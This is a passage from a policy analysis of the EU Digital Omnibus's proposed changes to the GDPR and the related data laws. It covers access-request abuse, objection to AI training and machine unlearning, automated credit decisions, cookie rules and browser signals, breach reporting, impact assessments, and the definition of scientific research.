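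Article 12(5) already lets a company refuse a request, or charge for it, if the company can prove that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission's proposal would also let a company treat an access request as excessive if the person abuses her rights for purposes other than protecting her data. The company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the request was excessive. In a recital, the Commission adds that broad and undifferentiated requests should also count as excessive, which would be a problem for people who make broad requests because they don't know what data the company has.

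The obvious target is people who file requests to make money. The Court of Justice decided such a case, *Brillen Rottler*, on 19 March 2026, four months after the Commission made its proposal. A man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of a family-run optician in Arnsberg, Germany, and asked for access to his data thirteen days later, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026). When the optician refused, he sought compensation. The optician argued that he was known for doing this to other businesses.

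The Court held that a company may refuse a request made solely to claim compensation afterwards. Inside Privacy's *EU Court Defines Limits to the GDPR Right of Access* explains that even a first request can be refused, because a request can be excessive by its nature as well as by its number. *When access requests become abusive*, from datenschutz notizen, warns against reading too much into the judgment, since the threshold is strict and few companies will be able to meet it.

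Under the ruling, wrongly refusing a genuine access request can itself entitle the person to damages, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU First Request for Access May Be Rejected as Abusive Under GDPR*. Someone who hands over their data in order to manufacture a claim gets no damages, because they caused the harm themselves.

MediaLaws' *Can the right of access be abused?* argues that the judgment must be read with two earlier ones. In *FT*, decided in 2023, a patient wanted his dental records to sue his dentist. The Court ruled that he didn't have to give a reason and was entitled to a free first copy even though his purpose had nothing to do with data protection. In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde*, decided in January 2025, a man had sent the Austrian regulator 77 complaints in about twenty months. The Court held that the number alone did not make them excessive and that the regulator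 had to show an abusive intention.

Together, the three rulings allow companies to refuse someone who invents a grievance, but not someone who wants evidence for a real one. The Commission's wording makes that distinction less clear. The dental patient was pursuing a purpose other than the protection of his data, and so is a journalist, or an employee preparing a claim for unpaid overtime. A company's lawyers will assume that the reference to other purposes adds something. One could argue that the text still requires abuse and that suing a dentist is not abuse, but then the reference would add nothing. In their joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS concluded that limiting the right of access to data protection purposes would contradict the case law, though they would accept a clarification of what counts as abuse.

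Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026), in *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for Parliament's consumer protection committee, report another objection, that companies would have to infer people's motives, which is hard to do fairly. Since nobody has to give a reason for a request, the rule would also penalise people who choose to give one. If the baker tells the bank that she suspects discrimination and may go to court, she gives it an argument for refusing that it wouldn't have if she had only asked for a copy of her data.

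The same study describes access as a "gateway right", because people use it to enforce other rights, including at work. Several Uber drivers from Britain and Portugal, backed by a union, went to the Dutch courts to get their data from the company. Uber argued that they were abusing the right of access because they really wanted material for disputes over pay and conditions. An Amsterdam court rejected that argument in 2021. Two years later the appeal court ordered further disclosure and found that Uber had used automated decisions to block some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, with little more than symbolic human involvement. The drivers could hardly have proved this without the data. Under the Commission's text, Uber could have argued that collective bargaining is a purpose other than data protection, and it would have needed only reasonable grounds to believe that the requests were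 excessive.

The European Trade Union Institute, a research centre linked to Europe's trade unions, has studied how the proposal could affect employees, which the Commission did not fully assess before making it. Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) reports the study's conclusion that the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights and make the misuse of their data harder to uncover. The institute is not neutral, and its findings are forecasts because the law is not yet in force. The Uber litigation is firmer evidence because a large employer used the argument that the amendment would strengthen.

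The governments have moved closer to the Court. EDRi reports that their February draft dropped the "reasonable grounds" standard and let a company refuse an access request only if it could demonstrate an abusive intention. Several governments then tried to bring that standard back. According to the Council of the EU, the Cypriot Presidency replied in June that a lower burden of proof would affect people's rights, depart from the latest case law and lead to more disputes. It still put the lower standard in square brackets, tied to objective circumstances, and asked governments which version they preferred. The June text also added criteria for when a regulator may treat complaints as excessive, so someone whose access request had failed could face a similar obstacle when complaining to the regulator.

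If the final test is a demonstrated abusive intention, Article 12(5) would mostly write *Brillen Rottler* into the GDPR. The optician would win his case, and the dental patient would still get his records. Under the bracketed wording, a bank could refuse the baker's request because it had found out that she once sued another lender, and she would have to persuade a regulator or judge that the bank's belief was unreasonable.

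### Objection before and after training

The baker may also want to keep her application out of the bank's next model. Article 21 lets her object to processing based on legitimate interest. An objection to direct marketing always succeeds, but any other must rest on grounds relating to her particular situation, such as an account history that shows payments to a divorce lawyer. The bank must then stop using the data for training unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh hers. It might argue that a model trained without refused applicants would misjudge future applicants, and a regulator could find that persuasive.

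The Commission's Article 88c would treat objections to AI training much like objections to direct marketing, so a person could object without giving reasons and the company could not override the objection. The Council's June text dropped the article, partly because its safeguards largely restated duties already in the GDPR, according to the same Presidency note. That is a fair description of several safeguards, but not of the right to object, because Article 21 lets a company continue processing if it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests. The Council's Article 88bis only refers back to Article 21, so the Commission's text is better for individuals on this point.

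How useful any of these versions is depends on when the person objects. Before training, a company can delete her record in seconds, so the EDPB counts a delay between collection and training in the company's favour. In April 2025, Meta promised to honour every objection from its European users, including those it had received the year before, but said it might still use what other people post about someone who has objected.

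Deleting a person's data does not change a model already trained on it. The only certain way to remove the data's influence is to retrain the model without it. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to reduce the retraining. The developer divides the training data into shards, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. If someone objects, the developer retrains only the model that used that person's data. With 20 shards, one objection means repeating about 5% of the training.

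The saving shrinks quickly when many people object. If *k* people object and their data are spread at random over *S* shards, with each person's data in one shard, the expected share of shards to retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ

With 20 shards and 100 objections, a developer should expect to retrain about 99% of the shards (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), which saves almost nothing over retraining the whole model. It could collect objections and retrain once a year, but the objectors' data would stay in use until then. Sharding also suits a bank's scoring model better than a language model, which usually loses quality if each part learns from only a fraction of the text.

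Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on the data. Maini, Feng, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) tested four basic methods in *TOFU*. They invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on the result. Then they tried to make the models forget between 2 and 20 of the authors. Because the authors were fictional, the models could not have learned about them elsewhere, and the researchers could compare each model with one that had never been trained on the forgotten authors. None of the four methods came close to matching that comparison model without worsening the answers about everyone else.

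*MUSE* (Shi, Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods for making a language model forget texts, using news articles and Harry Potter books. Most reduced word-for-word copying, but with seven of the eight, an observer could still tell from the model's behaviour which texts it had been made to forget. The methods also worked poorly when requests came one after another, as objections do.

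Material removed from a model can also return when the model is compressed. Developers often compress models by storing their numbers less precisely, so that they run on cheaper machines. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues tested removal methods designed to preserve a model's general ability. On average, models retained 21% of the supposedly removed knowledge before compression and 83% after it. The methods had changed the models' numbers so little that rounding undid most of the changes.

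These experiments used models that are small by today's standards, and removal methods may have improved since 2024. They also tested the removal of whole books and biographies, while an objector may want a single sentence removed. Even so, a regulator should not accept a developer's claim to have "unlearned" someone without seeing test results for the version customers use.

If someone objects, the developer can usually keep her data out of the next model and block answers about her in the current one. It is unclear whether that would satisfy the unconditional right to object that the Commission proposes in Article 88c. If the model contains her data, running it is arguably still processing them, and the proposed right has no exception for disproportionate effort. Article 9(5) does have one for sensitive data, but the proposal doesn't explain which rule prevails if a person whose diagnosis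 is in the model objects. Article 17 adds to the confusion because it requires erasure after an objection under Article 21 but doesn't mention Article 88c. Regulators would probably accept blocking for existing models, since the alternative is to retrain a language model for one person. It would be better for legislators to write that into the law, with a deadline for removing her data from later versions.

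### Human review

The baker's most urgent concern is the refusal. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the baker can demand human intervention, put her side of the case and contest the decision.

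Lenders and credit agencies used to be able to avoid Article 22's rules on automated decisions. The agency would say that it only calculated a score, and the bank would say that an employee made the decision, even if that employee always followed the score. The Court of Justice ended this in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a general ban that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

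In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, from February 2025, the Court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that a complicated formula would not be an adequate explanation, and that a company claiming trade secrets must submit them to the regulator or the court to weigh against the person's right of access. Such an explanation would let the baker find out if the agency had confused her with someone who went bankrupt.

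One of the Commission's two proposed changes to Article 22 would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which companies may make them. After *SCHUFA*, this may change little in practice, because a ban with three exceptions allows the same decisions as a permission limited to those three cases. But the article would no longer be worded as an individual right, and judges sometimes give weight to such wording.

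The other, more important change is that a contract could justify a fully automated decision even if a human could have made it. Regulators have so far read "necessary" narrowly, so a bank whose staff could reasonably assess applications has trouble showing that it needs to automate the decision. Under the new wording, the availability of staff would no longer count against the bank. Almost every lender has to decide whether to lend before it signs a contract, so almost all would meet the necessity condition.

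| How the lender decides | GDPR today | Commission proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses alone, though staff could have assessed the application | Allowed only if automation is necessary for the contract, or with explicit consent or a law that permits it | Allowed for the contract; the applicant can ask for human review |
| An employee nearly always follows the agency's score | The score is itself an automated decision and needs an exception | The same, but the contract exception is easier to meet |
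| An employee weighs the score against other evidence | Article 22 does not apply | Article 22 does not apply |

Suppose the bank receives 100,000 applications a year and refuses 30,000. If it can't show that automation is necessary and no other exception applies, its employees must take a real part in all 100,000 decisions. Under the Commission's text, they would review only the cases of people who asked for human review, or 1,500 cases if 5% of refused applicants did so. This appeals to lenders because it reduces their work, and many applicants would also prefer an answer in a minute to one in a week. Refused applicants would lose out if they didn't know they could ask for review or assumed the computer was right.

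Governments removed the change from their February draft, as EDRi noted with approval, and the Presidency's June list of GDPR simplifications doesn't include it. These drafts are strong but not conclusive evidence of the governments' final position, because the June text also dropped the article on AI, which returned in October. If the governments still exclude the change and Parliament follows its draft report, the Commission will have little support for its version in the trilogue.

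The baker would have some protection in any case. Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. A 2024 directive, with a deadline of 2 December 2026 for national laws, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. The Commission's rewording would matter most to people these laws don't cover, such as those whom software turns down for a flat, household insurance or a phone contract.

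## Cookies, breach reports and impact assessments

The Digital Omnibus would change the rules on cookie banners, on reporting data breaches, and on assessing risky uses of personal data before they begin. Regulators support the changes to breach reports and impact assessments, and governments have mostly kept them. On cookies, governments rejected the Commission's boldest proposal, which would have let people refuse tracking once, in their browser, instead of on every website.

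| | Present law | Commission proposal | Council mandate | Parliament draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data on devices | ePrivacy Directive: consent, with two exceptions | GDPR: consent, with four exceptions | ePrivacy Directive: consent, with six exceptions | Stronger protection against tracking (civil liberties draft); no vote yet |
| After a refusal | No explicit limit on asking again | No new request for six months | No new request for four months | No vote yet |
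| Browser signals | No explicit duty to obey them | Websites must obey them, except media | No duty to obey them | No vote yet |
| Breach reports to the regulator | Unless a risk is unlikely; 72 hours | Only if a high risk is likely; 96 hours | Only if a high risk is likely; 96 hours | No vote yet |
| Where to report | Separate channels for different laws | One EU portal | One portal per country | New cybersecurity measures (joint draft); no vote yet |
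| Impact assessments | National lists | EU-wide lists and a common template, adopted by the Commission | EU-wide lists and a common template, issued by the EDPB (June draft) | No vote yet |

Parliament's position is the least settled. Its draft report doesn't yet cover every issue because the political groups disagree, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break your rights are not*. The civil liberties committee's earlier draft would have deleted several of the proposed GDPR changes and strengthened protection against online tracking, as Tar (2026) reported in *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. The Advertising Information Group's industry newsletter, *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026*, describes the joint draft as backing simplification while trying to keep strong privacy safeguards.

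### Cookies and other access to devices

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device, for instance to remember her shopping basket or recognise her when she returns. Under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a website needs consent to store or read anything on a device, even if the information isn't personal data. The directive makes exceptions for transmitting a communication and for providing a service the user has explicitly requested. A website therefore doesn't need consent for a shopping basket cookie, but it generally does for one that counts visitors, so even a harmless website may have a consent banner.

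The Commission's Article 88a would move the rules for personal data on people's devices from the ePrivacy Directive to the GDPR. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) lists its new exceptions to the consent requirement, which cover aggregated audience measurement and security. Other information on devices would stay under the directive, and the EDPB and the EDPS warned that having two regimes side by side would create legal and technical difficulties. For example, the directive would keep its shorter list of exceptions, so a website might need consent to compile statistics from a technical setting that identifies nobody, but not to compile them from personal data. Under the Commission's new definition of personal data, the same cookie could be personal data for a shop that knows the customer but not for the shop's advertising partner, so the two would have to follow different laws.

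The Council mandate avoids this by keeping all device access in the directive. According to Cornelißen, it would add four exceptions to the existing two:

- a provider's own audience measurement, if the results are anonymous and aggregated and the data serve no other purpose
- audience measurement for media services under the EU's Media Freedom Act, with pseudonymised data and no tracking beyond the service
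- the technical security of the service or the device
- the measurement of contextual advertising, which matches the page on the screen and not the person reading it

The last exception partly meets the regulators' request that legislators favour contextual advertising over advertising based on people's behaviour. According to Rijo, it also covers capping, so a website would not need consent to limit how often a visitor sees the same advertisement.

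Both texts would require websites to let people refuse with one click. The French regulator, the CNIL, already requires refusing to be as easy as accepting, and in January 2022 it fined Google €150 million for making refusal harder. The CNIL could act alone because the GDPR's system of lead regulators doesn't apply to the ePrivacy Directive. If the cookie rules moved to the GDPR, a similar case against Google would normally go to the Irish regulator first. Like the Commission, the Council would have data protection authorities supervise the cookie rules, but under its text national laws would still have to implement the directive. Governments would have 24 months to write these laws, which could differ from country to country.

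Under the Commission's proposal, a website would have to wait six months after a refusal before asking again. The Council would reduce the wait to four months. Germany thought three months was enough and wanted exceptions that would let websites ask even sooner, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Someone who regularly visits 40 websites and always refuses could face about 80 requests a year under the Commission's rule, 120 under the Council's and 160 under Germany's. People who delete their cookies may see many more, because websites usually record a refusal in a cookie.

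### The dispute over browser signals

Article 88b was meant to make most of those requests unnecessary. A person would state her choice once in her browser, and websites would have to respect the browser's signal.

The duty on websites matters because most of them ignored an earlier signal, "Do Not Track", which browsers began offering around 2011. In 2023 a Berlin court ruled against LinkedIn for telling users that it did not respond to such signals, since a signal can be a valid objection under the GDPR, but there is still no general rule that websites must obey them. Germany has had rules for consent-management services since April 2025, but websites there can choose whether to take part. California, by contrast, enforces a signal called Global Privacy Control. The cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle a case that partly concerned its failure to respond to that signal.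 From January 2027, browsers must offer Californians an opt-out setting. A binding signal is therefore technically feasible, but California's stops the sale and sharing of data, and an EU signal would also have to express consent.

The browser signal was the only part of the package that civil society groups welcomed, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The regulators also supported it, but the Council's Presidency removed it from the compromise text in June. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, attributes the removal to intensive lobbying and names Google and Germany among the signal's opponents. Germany and France warned of harm to the European economy. Governments also discussed the lack of an impact assessment for the signal, according to the Council of the EU's 22 June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*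 (2026).

Advertisers have good reason to worry about an easy way to refuse tracking. In 2021, Apple began making iPhone apps ask permission to track people, and Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Publishers that sell advertising based on tracking could also lose money. They would depend on a competitor to present the browser setting fairly, because Google makes the most widely used browser and sells advertising itself.

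The Commission tried to address the publishers' concern by exempting media services from the duty to obey the signal. This would have protected some of their income, but readers would have kept seeing banners on news sites. It was also unclear how much the exemption would help the advertising companies that place cookies on those sites. Even after the signal was dropped, the German publishers' associations BDZV and MVFP argue in *Digital Omnibus Act* (2026) that the Council mandate endangers the funding of independent media.

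Berjon, a technologist who helped write the Global Privacy Control specification, makes the opposite economic argument in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*. Berjon rejects most of the Commission's GDPR changes but supports Articles 88a and 88b, and expects automated signals to improve the finances of businesses that depend on advertising, especially the media. Media revenue could rise if advertisers who can no longer track readers across websites pay more to appear beside good journalism. But advertisers could instead move their money to large platforms that have detailed data on their own logged-in users. The Apple case shows that tracking companies can lose revenue, but not that newspapers would receive it, so Germany's request for an impact assessment was reasonable on this point, whatever its motives.

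Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* that 19 groups asked the legislators in September to restore Article 88b, with signals that bind each controller for each purpose. Such signals would let someone allow a local newspaper to measure its advertising while refusing everyone else. They would also fit the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific, which a single "yes" to the whole web would not meet. But people would have to make more choices, and a badly designed settings page could be as tiresome as the banners.

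### What the device rules mean for AI developers

None of this has much effect on web scraping, because a crawler copies pages from a website's server and doesn't read anything from visitors' devices. It matters more to a company that wants to train a model on browsing histories, or that offers an assistant that reads the files and messages on someone's phone. If a user asks the assistant to find a train ticket in her email, reading the email is necessary for the service she requested, but copying it to train the next model isn't, so the company would need her consent for the copying under the present directive and either proposal.

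The exceptions for measurement also limit reuse. The June draft's recital on audience measurement rules out profiling and other unrelated purposes, so a newspaper that counts its readers without consent could not use the same personal data to train a system that recommends articles. For other data from devices, a further recital allows later uses based on legitimate interest if they pass the usual balancing test, but not if they depend on monitoring large parts of a person's online activity. Under that wording, a developer probably could not train a model on people's complete browsing histories without consent.

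The operator of a chatbot that shows advertisements might try to rely on the exception for contextual advertising. An advertisement for secateurs next to a question about pruning matches what is on the screen, though the user wrote part of it herself. Choosing the advertisement based on something she asked last week would be profiling, and the exception would no longer apply.

An AI agent browsing on someone's behalf, for example to book a hotel, may click "accept" just to get past a cookie banner, and it is doubtful that this counts as the user's consent. Users could set their choice in advance with a browser signal. Without one, developers would be wise to make their agents refuse by default.

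### Breach reports

A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to, for example, the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Article 33 of the GDPR requires the controller to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected if the risk is likely to be high.

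The Commission and the Council would both apply the higher threshold to reports to the regulator and allow 96 hours to file them. A company that discovered a leak at noon on Monday would have until noon on Friday instead of Thursday. It would still have to document breaches below the threshold, and a regulator could later ask for the records. The EDPB and the EDPS support both changes, which they expect to reduce the administrative burden considerably without affecting people's protection.

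That is probably right for a misdirected letter, but if companies report only the breaches they consider high-risk, the regulator will seldom hear about the cases they underestimated. At present, a regulator can read a report about a breach that the company considers fairly minor, disagree, and order the company to tell the people affected. A company that wants to avoid alarming its customers would also have a reason to judge the risk as less than high, because that judgment would usually decide whether it has to tell the regulator and its customers.

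AI companies have as much at stake as any other business that stores private conversations. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, including logs of users' chats. Such a leak would very likely be high-risk under any of the texts. A March 2023 bug in ChatGPT is harder to classify. It showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed payment details of about 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. Titles may be trivial or may reveal an illness, and a company would have to assess this quickly.

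It is also unclear when a model's output counts as a breach. Someone who gets around a chatbot's filters to extract a private address has arguably defeated a security measure, but the harm may be the same when a user receives the address in reply to an ordinary question and defeats no such measure. Both proposals provide for a common reporting template and a list of high-risk circumstances, which could deal with such cases. The Council's June draft adds a list of breaches that are not high-risk. It would also have the EDPB issue the lists itself, whereas under the Commission's proposal the Board would prepare them and the Commission would adopt them.

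### One portal or twenty-seven

An organisation hit by a cyberattack may have to report it several times. If criminals copied a bank's customer records, the bank might have to report to its data protection regulator under the GDPR and to its financial supervisor under DORA, with different forms and deadlines. The proposed EU portal, run by ENISA, would take both reports and those required by three other laws.

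Governments preferred national portals. According to the Council of the EU, the June draft would let each country connect its existing systems or build a new one, and would give countries 30 months instead of the 18 the Commission had planned. ENISA would run only a page with information on what companies must report and which portal to use. Czechia welcomed the flexibility, but Denmark would have preferred more simplification.

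The two designs would be about equally convenient for a company that operates in one country. Under the Council's version, a cloud provider with legal duties in eight countries might still have to use eight portals, unless the harmonised framework for cross-border incidents that White reports makes some of them unnecessary. National portals have a security advantage, because a central store of reports about Europe's weak points would be an attractive target. AI developers would gain less than banks from either design, because the AI Act isn't among the five laws the portals would serve and developers would still report serious incidents under it separately.

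### Impact assessments

Article 35 requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to create a high risk. The controller must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator. National regulators publish lists of processing that always requires an assessment, and may also list processing that does not need one.

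The Digital Omnibus would replace these with EU-wide lists of both kinds and add a common template and method. The regulators support the common lists and template. As with the breach lists, the Council's June draft would have the EDPB issue these documents, but the Commission could adopt the template in an implementing act.

The company in Lyon would almost certainly need an assessment anyway. Regulators' guidelines from 2017 list nine warning signs, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. Training a language model on scraped text involves at least two of them, large-scale processing and new technology. With a common template, the company would not have to adapt its assessment to different national expectations, and regulators could compare developers more easily. The template would do little to help the company judge how much its model memorises unless the EDPB included specific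 questions about training data and extraction tests.

The common lists could matter more to small companies that adapt existing models. For example, if the EDPB exempted shop chatbots that answer questions about opening hours and store no conversations, thousands of businesses could skip the assessment. An exemption for all customer service chatbots would be much too broad, because it would cover an insurer's chatbot that discusses people's illnesses. The June draft would have the EDPB review the lists at least every three years, a long time in AI development.

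The same Council draft would also extend the GDPR's duty to build data protection into products and services, which now applies only to controllers, to processors, within the limits of their own obligations. AI suppliers may notice this change sooner. When the Lyon company runs its chatbot for the bank, it would itself have to offer privacy-protective settings, for example by not keeping customers' conversations longer than necessary for the service.

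## Data supply: research reuse and the merged Data Act

The Commission wants the Digital Omnibus to increase the supply of data for AI as well as to relax the rules on using it. Its *Data Union Strategy* (2025), a policy paper published the same day as the Omnibus, calls data scarcity a structural bottleneck for innovation. The paper cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the datasets used to train language models double in size about every six months, and a related study suggesting that developers could exhaust publicly available training data between 2026 and 2032.

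When demand grows that fast, extra data don't last long. If the supply suddenly grew by a factor of *k*, developers would run out later by

½ log₂ *k* years

That is six months for a doubling and about 20 months for a tenfold increase, so Europe can hardly end the scarcity just by adding more data. But the open web contains little of the data that some specialised models need, such as scans for detecting tumours or machine records for predicting failures. The argument for opening up European data is therefore stronger for specialised models than for general chatbots.

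The proposal would make it easier for organisations to reuse personal data for scientific research. It would also merge four laws on data sharing and change many of their rules.

### Reusing personal data for research

Suppose an electricity supplier collects half-hourly meter readings from 400,000 households to bill them under a tariff that varies by time of day. The readings also show when people get up, go on holiday or start living alone. If the supplier wants to train a demand-forecasting model on them, the purpose limitation principle requires it to check under Article 6(4) of the GDPR whether forecasting is compatible with billing.

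Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, reuse for scientific research already does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if the controller follows Article 89(1), which requires it to use as little personal data as the research allows and to pseudonymise the data where possible. The Commission's proposal would instead state that such reuse is compatible. Under Recital 29 of the proposal, the controller would not have to apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4).

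In a preliminary opinion of January 2020, the EDPS advised researchers to consider the compatibility test anyway, particularly if the data had originally been collected for a very different purpose or outside research. Data collected to bill households meets both conditions. The new wording would make that advice obsolete, and the supplier could reuse the data without considering what its customers might think of the new use. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (February 2026) keeps the change, with small edits to the recital.

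Even if the reuse is presumed compatible, a supplier that relies on legitimate interest still has to balance that interest against its customers' rights. The ban on processing sensitive data also still applies. The research exception in Article 9 depends on an EU or national law that permits the processing, so a hospital that wanted to reuse its scans would still have to comply with, for example, its country's law on medical research.

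Processing that counts as research has other advantages for controllers. They may keep personal data for longer if they use the data only for research, and may refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the project. National laws can also restrict several of people's rights, including access. Companies that train AI models would benefit from all of these rules, so the definition of research is important.

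### Does building a commercial AI model count?

The GDPR's articles don't define scientific research, but under Recital 159 the term should be interpreted broadly to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research. The Commission would add a definition in Article 4(38), reproduced in Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026). The definition's opening words, "any research which can also support innovation", are circular. The research must also add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, follow the ethical standards of its field, and aim to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing. It may serve a commercial interest.

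The EDPS used a similar test in its 2020 opinion. Research had to follow the methods and ethical standards of its field, including independent oversight, and aim to increase society's collective knowledge and wellbeing, "as opposed to serving primarily one or several private interests". The Commission kept this aim but left out the wording on private interests. A project run mainly for its owner's profit could therefore qualify if it also aimed to benefit society, a claim most companies make about their products.

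The company in Lyon might be able to call the training of its chatbot research. It develops technology and arguably applies existing knowledge in a new way. Recital 28 calls for a systematic method and expressly includes industry and small firms. The company would find it harder to show that it aims to add to society's general knowledge. It has a decent case if it publishes its methods and results so that others can test them, but can hardly claim that aim if it keeps them secret. A regulator might also divide the work, accepting an experiment on how to stop models memorising addresses as research but not the production of the chatbot that the company sells. In practice one training run can serve both purposes, and the Commission's definition has no rule for that.

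The governments' first draft removed the definition of research, as EDRi noted with approval, but the Council's October mandate includes one. In late November, Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* welcomed the mandate as progress but asked the negotiators to define research by its nature and methods, whatever its expected contribution to innovation. It also asked that the definition cover basic and exploratory work and attempts to reproduce earlier results. That would help teams that test whether published AI results hold up, since their work may produce no new discovery or useful product. Some in industry complain that the governments' wording would in effect exclude companies.

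Parliament is divided too. Wyber reports that the joint draft report largely kept the Commission's definition. Its two lead authors, known as rapporteurs, have since tabled opposing versions. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, follows the OECD's template for research and development. The OECD's standard manual requires work to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, would drop the sentence on commercial interests and limit research to autonomous work in the public interest. The table shows how the definitions would probably apply to three hypothetical projects.

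| Project | Commission | Salla | Kaljurand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university trains a model to study how tumours grow and publishes it | Research | Research | Research |
| The electricity supplier's laboratory invents a forecasting method and patents it | Probably research | Probably research | Probably not |
| A company fine-tunes an existing model on customers' emails and sells the resulting chatbot | Doubtful | Probably not, because the work is routine | Not research |

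Other members want the text to mention AI explicitly. Some of their amendments would confirm that developing, training and testing AI systems can be research if the general conditions are met, while others, from the far left and the far right, would exclude these activities. A complete exclusion would be hard to apply because much of medicine and climate science now involves training models. The university in the table would lose its research status along with the chatbot company. Confirming that AI development can qualify would change little, since the Commission's text already allows it.

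Some members would rather have no definition. Wyber, writing from the perspective of universities and libraries, objects that regulators and courts would then continue to decide case by case what counts as research. They would have to do much of that anyway under the Commission's text, because they would need to judge whether a company's project aims at society's wellbeing. The OECD template looks easier to apply, but it also covers much corporate product development. Wyber also points out that the definition could affect law beyond data protection. EU copyright law has special rules for text and data mining by research organisations but does not define research, and the Commission is consulting on a wider copyright exception for research. A broad definition in the GDPR could therefore later strengthen a developer's claim to use copyrighted books.

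### Research without telling anyone

Article 13 of the GDPR requires organisations to tell people about a new use of data collected directly from them, with no exception for research. Article 14, which covers data obtained from other sources, has such an exception, and the Commission proposes adding a similar one to Article 13. Researchers would not have to notify people individually if doing so was impossible or took disproportionate effort.

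The exception makes sense for a hospital with patient records from 1995, because many of those patients have moved or died. The electricity supplier should not benefit from it, because it could add a paragraph about the forecasting model to its customers' bills at almost no cost. Companies that have old email addresses for some people and nothing for the rest fall in between, and they would probably be tempted to notify nobody.

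People can object to research on grounds relating to their own situation, but only if they know about it, and under the exception the supplier's customers might receive no notice. The presumption of compatibility would also mean that the supplier did not have to consider whether customers would expect the new use. The main remaining protection would then be the safeguards in Article 89(1), which the supplier applies itself.

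### Four data laws become one

The other route to more data is through changes to little-known laws. In *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi considers these changes as serious as the GDPR amendments and complains that they have received far less scrutiny. The table shows what each law does and what the Commission would do with it.

| Law | What it does now | What the Commission proposes |
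|---|---|---|
| Data Act (2023) | Gives users of connected products, such as cars, the data those products generate; lets public bodies demand companies' data in cases of exceptional need; makes it easier to change cloud provider | It would remain and absorb the others, with narrower government access, a new reason to withhold trade secrets and lighter duties for some older cloud contracts |
| Data Governance Act (2022) | Regulates data intermediaries and organisations that collect donated data; sets conditions for reusing protected public-sector data | Its main rules would move to the Data Act in a lighter form |
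| Open Data Directive (2019) | Makes public-sector information available for reuse, usually free or at low cost | Its rules would move to the Data Act and apply directly, with an option to charge very large companies more |
| Free Flow of Non-Personal Data Regulation (2018) | Stops governments from requiring companies to keep non-personal data in their country, except for public security | The ban would survive; national websites listing the remaining restrictions would no longer be compulsory |

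The merger should remove some confusion. A city that holds traffic data currently has to work out whether the Open Data Directive or the Data Governance Act applies, and the directive's effect depends on how each country has written it into national law. But merging four laws does not shorten the rules, and the Data Act would become a long law covering several loosely related subjects.

EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* (2026) warns that the changes could weaken safeguards, concentrate power and create uncertainty before the framework has been tested in practice. That is a fair objection to changing the Data Act, which had applied for less than ten weeks when the Commission proposed to amend it and which the Commission is scheduled to evaluate in 2028. The objection is weaker for data intermediaries, because the Commission already had an evaluation of the existing rules,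 which found them too strict for these services to finance themselves.

### Data intermediaries and donated data

A data intermediary connects organisations that have data with organisations that want them. It might let 300 farms offer their soil and harvest records to developers of agricultural software. The farms have to trust that it won't favour one buyer or use the records itself. The Data Governance Act therefore requires intermediaries to notify the authorities and keep the service in a separate legal entity from the rest of their business.

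The Commission would make the scheme voluntary. An intermediary could register and use an EU label if it followed a shorter list of rules. It would need only functional separation, such as a separate department with its own controls. Services without the label would not have to follow these rules, but the GDPR and competition law would still apply to them.

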